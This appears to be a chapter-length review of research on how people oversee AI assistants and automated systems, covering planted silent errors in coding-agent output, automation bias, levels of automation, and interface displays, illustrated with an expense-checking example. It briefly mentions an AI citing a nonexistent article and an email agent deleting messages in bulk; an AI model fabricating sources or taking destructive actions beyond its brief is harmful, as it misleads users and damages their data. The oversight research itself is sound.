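In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a coding agent's work. One of them, Pattie Maes, argued for delegating to agents in her 1997 debate with Ben Shneiderman.

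They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without much checking. Some knew they were doing it. Others realised only when something went wrong; one found that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist. One user said they checked an agent closely until they knew it was doing a good job. Another said they didn't go through much of what the agent did "unless it is not working". Both approaches are reasonable if errors are usually easy to notice.

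The main experiment tested what happens when it doesn't. The 36 participants were aged 19 to 35, and most rated their Python programming skills as intermediate. Each completed two rounds of three short tasks for software that manages gym-style classes and equipment. In every round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent error for another, and code with a visible error for the third. The researchers varied the order.

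Participants could read the requirements, edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before handing in each task, they had to pass automated checks, which the instructions said covered only basic functionality. The checks missed silent errors but caught visible ones, and a comment explained the problem when they did. Participants saw their results after the first round.

They resolved 28 of 71 silent errors (39%). One of the 72 planned cases had no usable outcome. The rate depended heavily on the task.

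| Task | Silent error | Resolved | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Show each machine's current status | Kept the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Kept a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
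| Combine duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different after sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total up members' bills | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The 39% could easily have been 20% or 60% with a different set of six errors, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Anyone who pays bills knows that refunds count, but the mistake in the class times was a single character in a comparison.

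### Feeling careful and being careful

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked the work. Behavioural oversight is what they observably do, such as reading the code or running a test. Effective oversight means finding and fixing the planted error.

Participants were often confident in the code even when they hadn't resolved the silent error. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases with a confidence rating, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when people resolved the error and 4.12 when they didn't. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. Asking users whether they were sure before they accepted the work would have stopped very few of these errors.

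Ratings of thoroughness were more useful, averaging 4.14 for resolved errors and 3.49 for unresolved ones. Sixteen people resolved one silent error and missed the other, and they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they resolved. But the ratings didn't work for comparing people, because someone who usually gave themselves a 5 hadn't necessarily checked more than someone who usually gave themselves a 3.

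Participants showed behavioural oversight in 65 of the 71 cases, meaning they did something beyond the required checks. The researchers traced how far each review got, and by their counts the 43 failures break down as follows.

| Where the review stopped | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked in general terms, such as by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the error | 5 |
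| Produced evidence of the error but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

In the billing task, for instance, rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero. Participants had to suspect refunds, or something like them, before a test could help, and many didn't. One said of the tests and checks that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Others asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests, which is reasonable if they know what those tests leave out.

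The five people who had the evidence but didn't recognise it may have shown automation bias, or they may have misread the output. We can't tell which from the study. The 39% figure counts only the errors people fixed, so the last four cases mean it slightly understates how often people noticed an error.

### Skill, time and a recent failure

Better programmers resolved more silent errors, with rates of 17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages mean little, but the direction is what we would expect. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Delegating a lot of work apparently didn't teach people how to review it. Similarly, experienced negotiators in the Food Without Borders experiment didn't ask the chat assistant for a wider range of analysis.

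Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they dealt with the silent error and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Part of this difference may be the time they took to repair the error after finding it, so it doesn't show that reviewing more slowly catches more errors. The billing task had the highest success rate and the shortest average time, just over six minutes. Extra time probably helps only if people spend it on the right question.

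When people resolved an error, they spent about 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% when they didn't resolve it. They may have been reading or thinking. A manager who judged reviewers by their clicks and keystrokes would have rated the unsuccessful attempts higher.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, though only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent errors that came directly after a visible one, but 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between. One success may have been enough to restore their trust.

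The finding would be important if it held up, but the 11 cases came from just six people. Different tasks also appeared in different positions, and some were much harder than others. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for this, but they still call it suggestive rather than conclusive. Over the whole experiment, people did about equally well on silent errors before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%). The counts also differ by one, since 40% of 35 cases is 14 but the two groups add up to 13. One of the reported significance tests fits 13 of 24 for the first group, so the discrepancy probably doesn't weaken the comparison.

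The evidence for improvement between rounds comes from more people. Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent errors in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they were much more likely to recognise an error. Between rounds, they saw the results of their first three tasks, which one said made them think "there might be a trap in the questions". The improvement resembles the benefit of exposure to failures in Bahner's experiment. But nobody did the second round without seeing results, so practice could explain some of the gain.

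We also can't tell whether participants got better at distinguishing wrong code from right code or just more suspicious, because the paper doesn't report false alarms for the 72 correct tasks.

Moray and Inagaki's objection also applies here. Little depended on the code, and one participant who had put in less effort said the tasks "felt low stakes". But participants knew that the automated checks were incomplete, and a third of the tasks contained a silent error. At that rate, extra checks would be worthwhile for almost any code that mattered. The high confidence is harder to excuse, because someone who sensibly decides not to check should be less sure that the work is right.

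In an office, errors would usually be rarer, which would probably lead people to check less, and the stakes would usually be higher, which would probably lead them to check more. The 39% therefore can't be used to predict how the finance officer would do. The study also doesn't show whether forms or chat work better, because everyone used the same workspace, which had both a structured task brief and a box for free-text questions.

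### From gauges to text and code

The older findings about silence apply well to AI assistants. People treat a passed check or an unflagged row like a warning light that stays off, as evidence that all is well, but it shows only that one detector found nothing. The finding about divided attention probably applies too, since people delegate work to an assistant largely so that they can do something else. Nobody has repeated the 1993 experiment with text, but it would be worth doing to learn whether a reviewer with nothing else to do catches most silent errors in a report.

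The finance officer is under much less time pressure than a pilot. The officer can go back to row 141 later, while a pilot who misses a gauge reading may not get another chance. Much of what Bainbridge says about taking over depends on how quickly the operator must act, and she ends by noting that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure. The half-hour limit on vigilance is also hard to apply here because it concerns people waiting for a rare event, while a reader decides when to move to the next row. Still, reading 171 passes in a row is probably about as monotonous as watching a steady gauge.

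The two studies also required different kinds of checking. In the flight simulator, participants could compare the aid's advice with instruments that showed the true state of the aircraft, so they mostly had to look in the right place. Participants in the agent study had no such instrument for code. They had to construct the evidence themselves, and in half the cases they never did. The researchers tracked participants' eyes, but general gaze patterns didn't reliably distinguish resolved errors from missed ones. Counting what people look at is a reasonable way to measure complacency in a control room, but it is less informative for code because someone can read every line of a program without checking anything that matters.

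Expense claims fall in between. The officer can answer most questions about a claim by opening its receipt, and an interface can make that easier. A summary of a 90-page contract is more like the code, because if the summary omits a clause, the reader has nothing on the page to look up.

Users can also know how reliable an assistant is on average without knowing where it goes wrong. The classic experiments used a narrow task with one overall failure rate. An assistant, by contrast, might convert currencies correctly a thousand times and then misread a handwritten receipt, and its record on currencies is weak evidence of how well it reads receipts.

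Bainbridge's concern about fading skills seems relevant, although the evidence so far is thin. One interviewee said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI. The experiment found that skill helps people catch errors, but it was too short to show whether using an agent erodes that skill.

Her point about the impossible task applies to some users much more than others. The finance officer can check any single verdict and lacks only the time to check them all. One participant in the coding study knew what the program should produce but didn't understand all of its code, and he accepted it after running the tests. More time wouldn't have helped him much unless he used it to learn how the code worked.

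## How much the system does and at which stage

How much checking is left to the user depends partly on how much of the work the assistant does. The finance officer's workflow reads receipts, compares claims with the policy and gives verdicts, and she then decides what to pay. If her colleague had also connected it to the payment system, the form would still have the same four fields, but she would learn of a wrong verdict only after the money had been paid.

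### Four stages, each with its own level

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides a framework for deciding what to automate and how far. It divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. In a hospital, for example, a system might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, and run the pump that delivers the drug.

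Designers can set a different level of automation at each stage. At the decision stage, a system might offer a few options, carry out its own choice unless someone vetoes it, or go ahead without asking. The stages are largely independent, so a doctor can receive a fully automated diagnosis and still choose the treatment without the system's help.

The degree of automation combines how much of a task the system does with how far it goes from gathering information towards deciding and acting. Here is the expense check at five settings.

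| Setting | Acquire | Analyse | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Assistant finds each receipt | Officer | Officer | Officer |
| Comparison | Assistant | Assistant converts the amount and shows the rule beside it | Officer | Officer |
| Recommendation | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant suggests "pay" or "refuse", officer confirms each one | Officer |
| Veto | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant decides unless the officer objects by Friday | Assistant |
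| Full automation | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant pays, writes to the travellers and sends a monthly summary |

Her actual workflow is somewhere between comparison and recommendation. A "pass" verdict is formally analysis, since it only means that the assistant found no breach. But if she pays every item that passes without reading it, the assistant is in effect making the decision, even though nobody has changed its settings.

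Some pairs of systems can't be ranked this way. One workflow might analyse all 200 claims thoroughly and recommend nothing, while another looks only at hotel bills but suggests what to do about each. The first does more at an early stage, the second goes further towards a decision, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other.

### Out of the loop

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening in the system they are responsible for, what it means, and what is likely to happen next. Researchers often measure it by pausing a simulation and asking participants for current values, such as the simulated aircraft's altitude. People who lose this awareness because a machine is doing the work are "out of the loop" and may struggle when they have to take over.

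Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested different levels of automation using a navigation task and an expert system, a rule-based program that gives advice or makes decisions. When the expert system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they kept over the task. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people followed the system's work instead of working things out themselves.

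An officer who has converted 40 Swiss receipts herself learns, without trying, that the sales team often goes to Basel. If she has only read 40 rows of amounts in euros, she has no reason to know this and would be less likely to question the currency of claim 141, the Swiss dinner.

The drawback measured in the experiment was a delay, though, and she has plenty of time. If the assistant stops working, it hardly matters that she needs a few extra minutes to remember how the policy treats hotel breakfasts. The passive-processing explanation is more relevant to her than the delay.

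### The lumberjack effect

Designers face a trade-off if more automation helps people while it works but leaves them worse off when it fails. Human-factors researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defend the effect against critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). Their main evidence is a meta-analysis that three of them published with Huiyang Li in 2014. It covered 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation.

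The original experiments rarely reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used ranks. Within each experiment, it ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by result, counting differences that weren't statistically significant as ties. It then calculated Kendall's tau (τ), which measures how well two rankings agree. Without ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs.

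Three degrees of automation can be compared in three pairs. If performance rises with automation in all three pairs, τ is +1. If it rises in two and falls in one, τ is 0.33. The table shows the averages across experiments.

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ | Results as automation increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 12 better, 3 no difference, 1 worse |
| Performance on a second task | 8 | +0.29 | 3 better, 5 no difference |
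| Workload people reported | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 4 no difference, 2 higher |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 lower, 4 no difference, 2 higher |
| Performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 4 no worse |

These figures measure how consistently the order held, not how large the differences were. A τ of −0.34 could come from many tiny losses or a few very large ones, so it doesn't mean that performance fell by a third.

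The benefit in routine use is well supported, but the other results are much less certain. The evidence that more automation makes work feel easier is weaker than reported. The paper gives a one-tailed p-value of about 0.05, but its test statistic (t = −1.28, from 12 experiments) corresponds to about 0.11.

The meta-analysis concludes that people are much more vulnerable to failures once a system chooses the action for them, perhaps because making the choice keeps them aware of the situation. Six experiments included at least one system that helped people understand the situation and another that also selected an action. Across these experiments, τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because the meta-analysis's table of results shows that only two of the six experiments measured performance after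 a breakdown. Their values were −0.82 and −1.00, so the −0.90 is roughly the average of two numbers, and both experiments were by researchers who also worked on the meta-analysis.

The meta-analysis also found no threshold below which automation improved performance without adding risk. On average, each step up in automation seemed to bring some additional risk. "Medium automation is best" is therefore too simple a rule, although earlier researchers, including Endsley and Kiris, had suggested that intermediate levels might keep people involved while still improving performance.

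"Breakdown" here means that the automation stopped and people had to do its job by hand. The finance officer would notice that at once, but a workflow that keeps running and gives wrong verdicts would be harder for her to detect. When people in these experiments followed wrong advice or missed something the system hadn't flagged, the meta-analysis counted this as a sign of lost situation awareness. The −0.29 is therefore a better guide to silent errors than the −0.34, although it combines such mistakes with results from questionnaires and tests of what people knew.

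### Stating a condition or commanding an action

One of the six boundary experiments did test wrong advice. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no decision aid, nine had a status display that showed the icing condition, and nine had a command display that showed what to do about it.

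Both displays drew on a smart icing system. Bragg and colleagues (2002) describe a system of this kind, which detects ice by measuring how it affects the aircraft's performance and control. In the experiment, the aid was sometimes wrong.

Pilots using either display handled the ice better than pilots without an aid when the information was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate. The drop in performance was particularly large with command displays and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. The experiment had nine pilots in each group, so it is better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size.

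A status display for claim 141 might show "Dinner, €118, limit €120", while a command display would show "Pay". An officer who sees the amounts can ask where the 118 came from, but one who sees only "Pay" can only decide whether to comply. However, the assistant misread the currency, so the status line is wrong too, and the pilots did worse than the unaided group even when they got only a description of the condition. Removing the recommendation would probably reduce the damage from the assistant's mistakes without eliminating it.

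The finding about unfamiliar conditions is a problem for office workflows. A company has the most reason to want help with unusual claims, such as those for a trade fair or a trip that spans a change of policy, but its staff may be least able to tell when the help is wrong on these claims.

### Nuclear crews who didn't show the trade-off

The lumberjack effect has persistent critics. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis tested anyone other than students. One of these four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Another tested air traffic controllers and found no effect on any measure. They argue that the meta-analysis may predict how students do on a laboratory task after a few hours' training but offers little to designers of complex systems.

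Jamieson and Skraaning later tested the effect themselves in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), where licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews used a computerised procedure system with four settings, from manual to highly automated. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, although it had been predicted to fall. Automation had no clear effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with faults. In their 2018 paper, they preview what appears to be the same experiment and describe the effect on awareness as large (partial η² = 0.30, meaning that automation accounted for 30% of the variation left after setting aside other measured sources).

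Wickens and colleagues replied that this wasn't a proper test. Their most important objection is that the procedure system never failed. The fault was a plant valve that didn't close, and it isn't surprising if a working aid helps people deal with a fault elsewhere. In the expense check, the equivalent would be a forged receipt that the assistant reads correctly, which is a different problem from the assistant giving a wrong verdict.

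They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't compare routine work with failures. The operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts. Wickens and colleagues thought the critics had dismissed these ratings too quickly.

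With only eight crews, the experiment could also have missed a real loss of performance. The evidence on the other side has the same weakness, since several of the experiments in the meta-analysis were small too. Low power can't explain why situation awareness rose, though that result depends on whether the questionnaire measured awareness.

Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) answers these objections and maintains its sceptical conclusion. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that the meta-analysis lacked experiments with real operators, and consider it an open question whether the effect extends to complex work.

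Part of the disagreement may arise because the crews worked through one procedure together with little else competing for their attention, whereas many people use automation so that they can do something else. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, finds that drivers who turn to other tasks while using automation have worse situation awareness than when driving manually. Similarly, people in the older flight simulation monitored automation well if they had nothing else to do. However, this explanation remains a guess, because the 2014 meta-analysis found no sign that the number of tasks changed the trade-off.

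Like the nuclear crews, the finance officer knows her job, and like the students, she has an assistant that is sometimes wrong. It would be reasonable for her company to treat the lumberjack effect as a risk and test for it, but not to use −0.34 or any other figure from the meta-analysis to predict how many errors she will miss.

### Do workflows weaken oversight?

The lumberjack effect is that the more a system automates, the worse people are at recovering when it fails. Someone could argue from this that pre-configured workflows weaken oversight, because they automate more of a task than open chat does.

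The claim that workflows automate more is false as a general rule, because either interface can start a task at any degree of automation.

| | Assistant gathers or compares evidence | Assistant decides and acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Pre-configured workflow** | The form returns each receipt beside the claim and the relevant rule. The officer gives every verdict. | The form runs every month, pays the claims that pass and refuses the others. |
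| **Open chat** | "Show me the original amount and currency on every receipt from Switzerland." | "Check these claims, pay whatever is fine and write to everyone else." |

The workflow in the top left leaves more decisions to the officer than the chat request in the bottom right does. If the lumberjack effect holds, she should be better able to recover from a system failure when using the workflow. Summer Yue's email agent, which deleted messages in bulk, also took instructions in ordinary sentences.

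Most workflows may automate more than most chats, because people build workflows to save repeated labour. In the comparison with nine data workers, the structured tool planned and ran analyses that chat users had to run themselves. But chats now start agents too, and finding out whether workflows automate more in a typical office would require counting what staff hand over through each interface. Even if they do, the problem would be the degree of automation, which a company could reduce while keeping the structured workflow.

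Findings about recovery are also weak evidence about oversight. The experiments on breakdowns mostly measured whether people could do the job by hand once the machine had stopped. Oversight includes noticing that a running system is wrong, and evidence on that comes from other measures and from experiments like the one with the icing displays. A workflow could leave an officer badly out of practice at checking claims by hand and still make a wrong verdict very easy to see.

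The interface does, however, affect how visible the degree of automation is. In a chat, the degree can rise mid-conversation. The officer might ask which claims break the policy, read the answer, and type "OK, deal with them." She has then moved from analysis to action, perhaps without deciding whether "deal with" includes refusing payment. In a workflow, the degree stays fixed during the task because her colleague chose it when he built the workflow. But she may not know what he chose, especially if the button is just labelled "Start".

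### Setting the form and the degree separately

Some industries have found that a single scale of automation doesn't fit their equipment. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a report for the US aviation regulator about airlines that had based their policies on a simple scale of levels. Pilots can combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many ways, and several airlines concluded that no such scale existed. They changed their policies to let pilots choose a suitable combination. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful for design, and nobody said yes.

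This criticism applies more to the single ladder than to asking what the system does at each stage. A designer can still decide separately whether the assistant should read receipts, interpret them, choose an outcome, and carry it out, without first choosing between a form and a chat.

There is a precedent in nuclear plants for varying how much the system does while keeping its form much the same. The crews in the disputed simulator study used one kind of computerised procedure at four settings. Hall and colleagues (2023) compared several types of computer-based procedure. The simplest closely resembles the paper version on a screen, while more elaborate ones can include plant readings or equipment controls. The results only partly supported their predictions, but they found some performance benefits for procedures that showed the readings and left the controls elsewhere.

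The finance officer's colleague could similarly set up the workflow to collect the receipts and convert the currencies for every claim, recommend nothing, and keep payment as a separate step that only she can start. The workflow could also treat claims differently, for example by deciding on train tickets under €30 itself and leaving hotel bills to her.

Her time is the main cost. Suppose she needs 20 seconds to decide on a claim when the receipt, amount and rule are side by side. For the 171 claims that the assistant would have passed, that is 57 minutes, or €38 at €40 an hour. If 3% of those passes are wrong, there are about five errors to find. If she catches them all, it is worth having her decide these claims when the errors cost more than about €7.40 each on average. In the earlier calculation, where each check took two minutes, the threshold was €44. She won't catch them all, so the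 true threshold is somewhat higher than €7.40, but it could still be low enough that full automation would lose more to errors than it saves in her time, except on very small claims.

The same calculation can support more automation. If the claims are all for train tickets at fixed prices and almost never wrong, an hour of her attention isn't worth the €38 it costs, and the company might do better to let the assistant pay them and to check a sample each quarter. The case for involving her in decisions is strongest when mistakes are expensive or hard to reverse, or when she would have to take over at short notice.

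Claim 141 is a difficult case for any plan that relies on a person making the decision. The assistant made its mistake at the first stage, when it read 118 francs as 118 euros. A workflow that only gathered evidence could make the same mistake, show "€118" beside "limit €120", and leave the decision to her. She would still have got it wrong unless the screen also showed her the receipt.

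## What the interface shows the person who reviews

The finance officer can check claim 141 in about 20 seconds if the receipt is beside the amount, but she needs about two minutes if she has to find the receipt in a folder first. The verification cost, which is the time and effort a user needs to find out whether an output is right, depends heavily on the display.

Her earlier rule for when to check a claim assumed that a check always finds the mistake. Displays differ in this respect too, so a better rule is to check if

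p × q × L > c,

where q is the chance that this kind of check reveals the mistake, c is the verification cost, and p and L are still the chance and the cost of a wrong verdict. If a 20-second check reveals only half the mistakes, the earlier threshold of €7.40 doubles to about €15. Reading the row "Dinner, €118, limit €120" takes her three seconds, but q is zero for a currency mistake, so even those three seconds are wasted.

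The reviewer usually doesn't know how likely her check is to find a mistake. A check that can't find the mistake may feel as careful as one that can, so a display that makes checks quick but uninformative can do harm.

### Why people skip expensive checks

In the 1993 flight simulation, people monitored automation well when they had nothing else to do. *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a systematic review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), found that automation bias also appeared in people with a single task, typically when they had to diagnose something rather than monitor it and when the answer was complex to verify. They conclude that the bias seems to be related to the mental load of the decision, and suggest reducing that load. Their evidence is patchy, since studies reported the bias in very different ways and few tested it statistically against a control condition.

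*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) reports that, in experiments on electronic prescribing, fewer participants opened the relevant drug references when software gave them incorrect advice than when they had no such software. Less time spent on the references was associated with more errors of both omission and commission.

However, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a related experiment, found that neither more complex tasks nor interruptions affected these errors, which is a problem for the mental load explanation. The paper still treats verification as the key to avoiding the errors, but notes that the remedies researchers had tried, including some aimed at verification, had little success. In *Automation bias*, an earlier review of clinical software, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) list some possible remedies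 that involve the display: the position of advice on the screen, up-to-date confidence levels, and information in place of a recommendation.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats checking as a choice. A person can accept the AI's answer, do the task alone, or verify the answer, perhaps with the help of an explanation. People weigh the effort of each option against the benefit of being right. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations didn't stop people from accepting wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that those explanations took too much effort to use. If a question is about a short passage, for example, reading an explanation of the answer takes about as much effort as reading the passage.

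In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to how many wrong answers people accepted when the maze was easy, but reduced the number when it was hard, because checking an explanation was then much less work than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to understand helped more, and people also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money. Mazes are a favourable case for explanations, since anyone can follow a route and see whether it reaches the exit.

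An explanation for claim 141 might read "€118 is below the €120 limit". The officer can check that comparison in a second, but it repeats the assistant's misreading of the currency. A small image of the receipt line, "CHF 118.00", takes about as long to read and shows that the amount is in Swiss francs.

### One mistake in seven displays

The table shows how claim 141 might appear in seven common kinds of display, and one mistake each would be better at revealing.

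| Display | What she would see of claim 141 | A mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chat transcript | Nothing, because the reply lists only breaches and unclear cases | An instruction she forgot to give, such as the trade fair exception |
| Marked changes | No mark, if the assistant left "118" as it was in the spreadsheet | An amount that the assistant altered |
| Citations | "€118", with a link to the receipt | A misread figure, if she follows the link |
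| Flagged uncertainty | No flag | A smudged receipt that the model could barely read |
| Full trace | "Amount 118, limit 120, pass", among thousands of lines | A receipt that failed to open |
| Summary of steps | "Converted all amounts to euros" | A step that the assistant skipped |
| Requirements and assumptions | A tick beside "All amounts in euros", or the assumption "No currency code means euros" | A rule that the assistant applied without asking her |

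The reviewer has a reasonable chance of catching the error in claim 141 only if she reads the citation or the stated assumption. The assumption is more useful because it would also lead her to every other Swiss receipt that the assistant misread in the same way.

### Long conversations

A chat transcript keeps every message in order, so it is a good record of the instructions but a poor record of the result. If the officer asks for the full list of verdicts and then has the assistant correct a few, the current verdicts are spread over several messages.

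For *Conversations in Space*, Amin, Adatepe and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who used chat assistants heavily at work. One sometimes asked for a piece of code again instead of scrolling back about 20 messages to find the version that worked. This is wasteful and risky, since the new version hasn't been tested. Another had to re-read a whole conversation after an hour's break. Six of the eight kept important outputs in separate documents.

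Someone who asked for changes to the third paragraph of an essay received a different version of the whole essay, so the other paragraphs needed checking again even if they had already been checked. One person avoided asking for changes to text that was 90% right, for fear of losing the parts that already worked.

The researchers then built CanvasConvo, which shows the same conversation both as a chat and as a map with branches, and 24 people used it for their own work over five days. Participants mostly wrote in the chat and used the map to navigate, compare alternatives and return to earlier points. Some ignored the map, including one who said they kept scrolling from force of habit. Amin and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone caught more mistakes, so their study is good evidence that people lose track of long chats, but not of how many errors they miss as a result.

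### Marked changes in InkSync

Marked changes show the reviewer what is new, so she doesn't have to compare two full versions. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) presents InkSync, a text editor based on GPT-4 that marks changes this way. It underlines the assistant's suggestions in the document, shows inserted and deleted words in different colours, and lets the user accept or dismiss each suggestion. In the team's survey of 64 professionals, 17% said that when a chat assistant returned a revised document, they copied all of it.

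InkSync can also be used to compare preset tools with open chat. Each preset tool, called a Marker, checks for one kind of problem, such as typos or informal phrases. In the first study, participants edited a template email about a trip. They had to make the language correct and formal and add recommendations suited to the destination and the recipient. The table gives averages for five of the six interfaces.

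| Interface | Language problems left | Tailored recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12.9 | 2.9 |
| Plain chat beside the document | 12.8 | 4.3 |
| Chat with marked changes | 11.6 | 5.5 |
| Preset tools | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| All of InkSync's editing tools | 5.2 | 4.9 |

The preset tools were clearly better for the task their designers had foreseen but useless for the one they hadn't. The officer's form and her chat involve roughly the same trade-off. People did best overall when they had both kinds of tool.

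Marked changes alone made less difference. People edited faster with them than with the plain chat, but the improvements in both columns were small enough to be due to chance.

Emails from interfaces with a chat or similar conversation were also more likely to contain a major factual error, such as a bike tour for someone with limited mobility (14.8%, compared with 6% of other emails). The chat also added more facts, so there was more to get wrong.

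In the second study, Laban and colleagues tested three ways to help people check AI-written text. InkSync warned users when a suggestion contained new information, suggested search queries to verify it, and showed a later auditor all the AI-written text in the document. The researchers instructed the model to put subtle errors in about half its suggestions. Each of the 35 participants edited one email without help and another with the warnings and search queries, and then audited an email that a participant had edited.

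Participants kept 23.4% of the wrong suggestions out of their emails without help, and 43.5% with the warnings and searches. The paper's introduction says that verification reduced the number of accepted errors by 44%, but this seems to confuse the share of errors kept out with the drop in errors accepted. The average number accepted fell from 2.3 to 1.7, or by about a quarter. The introduction also credits "up to 73%" to auditing, but that is the share of errors that editors and auditors caught together when both had help. It is still more than three times the share caught with neither auditing nor help.

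The checks were fairly quick, averaging 44 seconds each. But with every aid switched on, editors still accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions. This is probably partly because the warning marks a suggestion as new without indicating whether it is wrong. A reviewer who sees it on every restaurant and museum still has to decide which ones to look up.

The experiment is one of the few to count the errors users caught, but both conditions used the same chat, so it compares kinds of checking help and doesn't test forms against chat. Everyone also seems to have started with the unaided email, and participants may have become suspicious by the second. The paper doesn't report how many correct suggestions they rejected, so we can't tell whether they got better at spotting errors or just rejected more suggestions.

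A reviewer who reads only the marked passages won't see errors that the assistant should have fixed but didn't, such as the "118" in claim 141.

### Citations and highlighted uncertainty

A citation makes a claim easier to check by taking the reader to the source. It works well for claims the reader can check directly against the source, such as the amount on a receipt. It doesn't help the reader notice receipts the assistant never opened or a rule the assistant failed to apply.

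Highlighted uncertainty is supposed to show which sources are worth opening. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested it with 192 people who had a degree but no medical job. Each answered eight hard medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. The answers included links, and there was a search panel beside them. One group saw no uncertainty. The other three saw either a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or the answer with its less certain words shaded red. (Experiments described later express uncertainty in words instead.)

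None of the three uncertainty displays made people significantly more accurate. Accuracy was 65.7% without a display and between 61.7% and 64.8% with one. In all four groups, people accepted roughly half the wrong answers.

People who saw uncertain words shaded agreed with the AI in 73.0% of cases, compared with 67.4% for those who saw no uncertainty display. One possible reason is that the shading made the unshaded words look safer.

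People who saw the diagram of steps checked less. They clicked a link on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group shown no uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Checking less could be sensible if the diagram showed them when they didn't need to check. They searched about twice as often when the AI was wrong (34%) as when it was right (16%), so their checks may have been better targeted, but they didn't get more answers right.

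The scores themselves are part of the problem. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept the model's own scores even when they were poor, because current methods often give high confidence to wrong answers. The shading showed how probable the model found each word, not whether the statement was true. Once the officer's assistant has mistaken 118 for an amount in euros, it will probably give the euro sign a high probability. Each group also saw scores from a different method in a different kind of picture, so the level of detail may not have caused the differences.

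### Three studies of an agent's trace

A trace is the record an agent shows of its plan, actions and reasons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people review traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, a research agent that operates a web browser. Its trace contains the plan, a description of every action, interim summaries and screenshots. Users can also edit the plan and approve important actions, which the next section covers.

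In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could step in at any time. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the pizza order was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts and the list of tuna recipes in 5 of 10. The estimate of how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium was wrong in 10 of 12.

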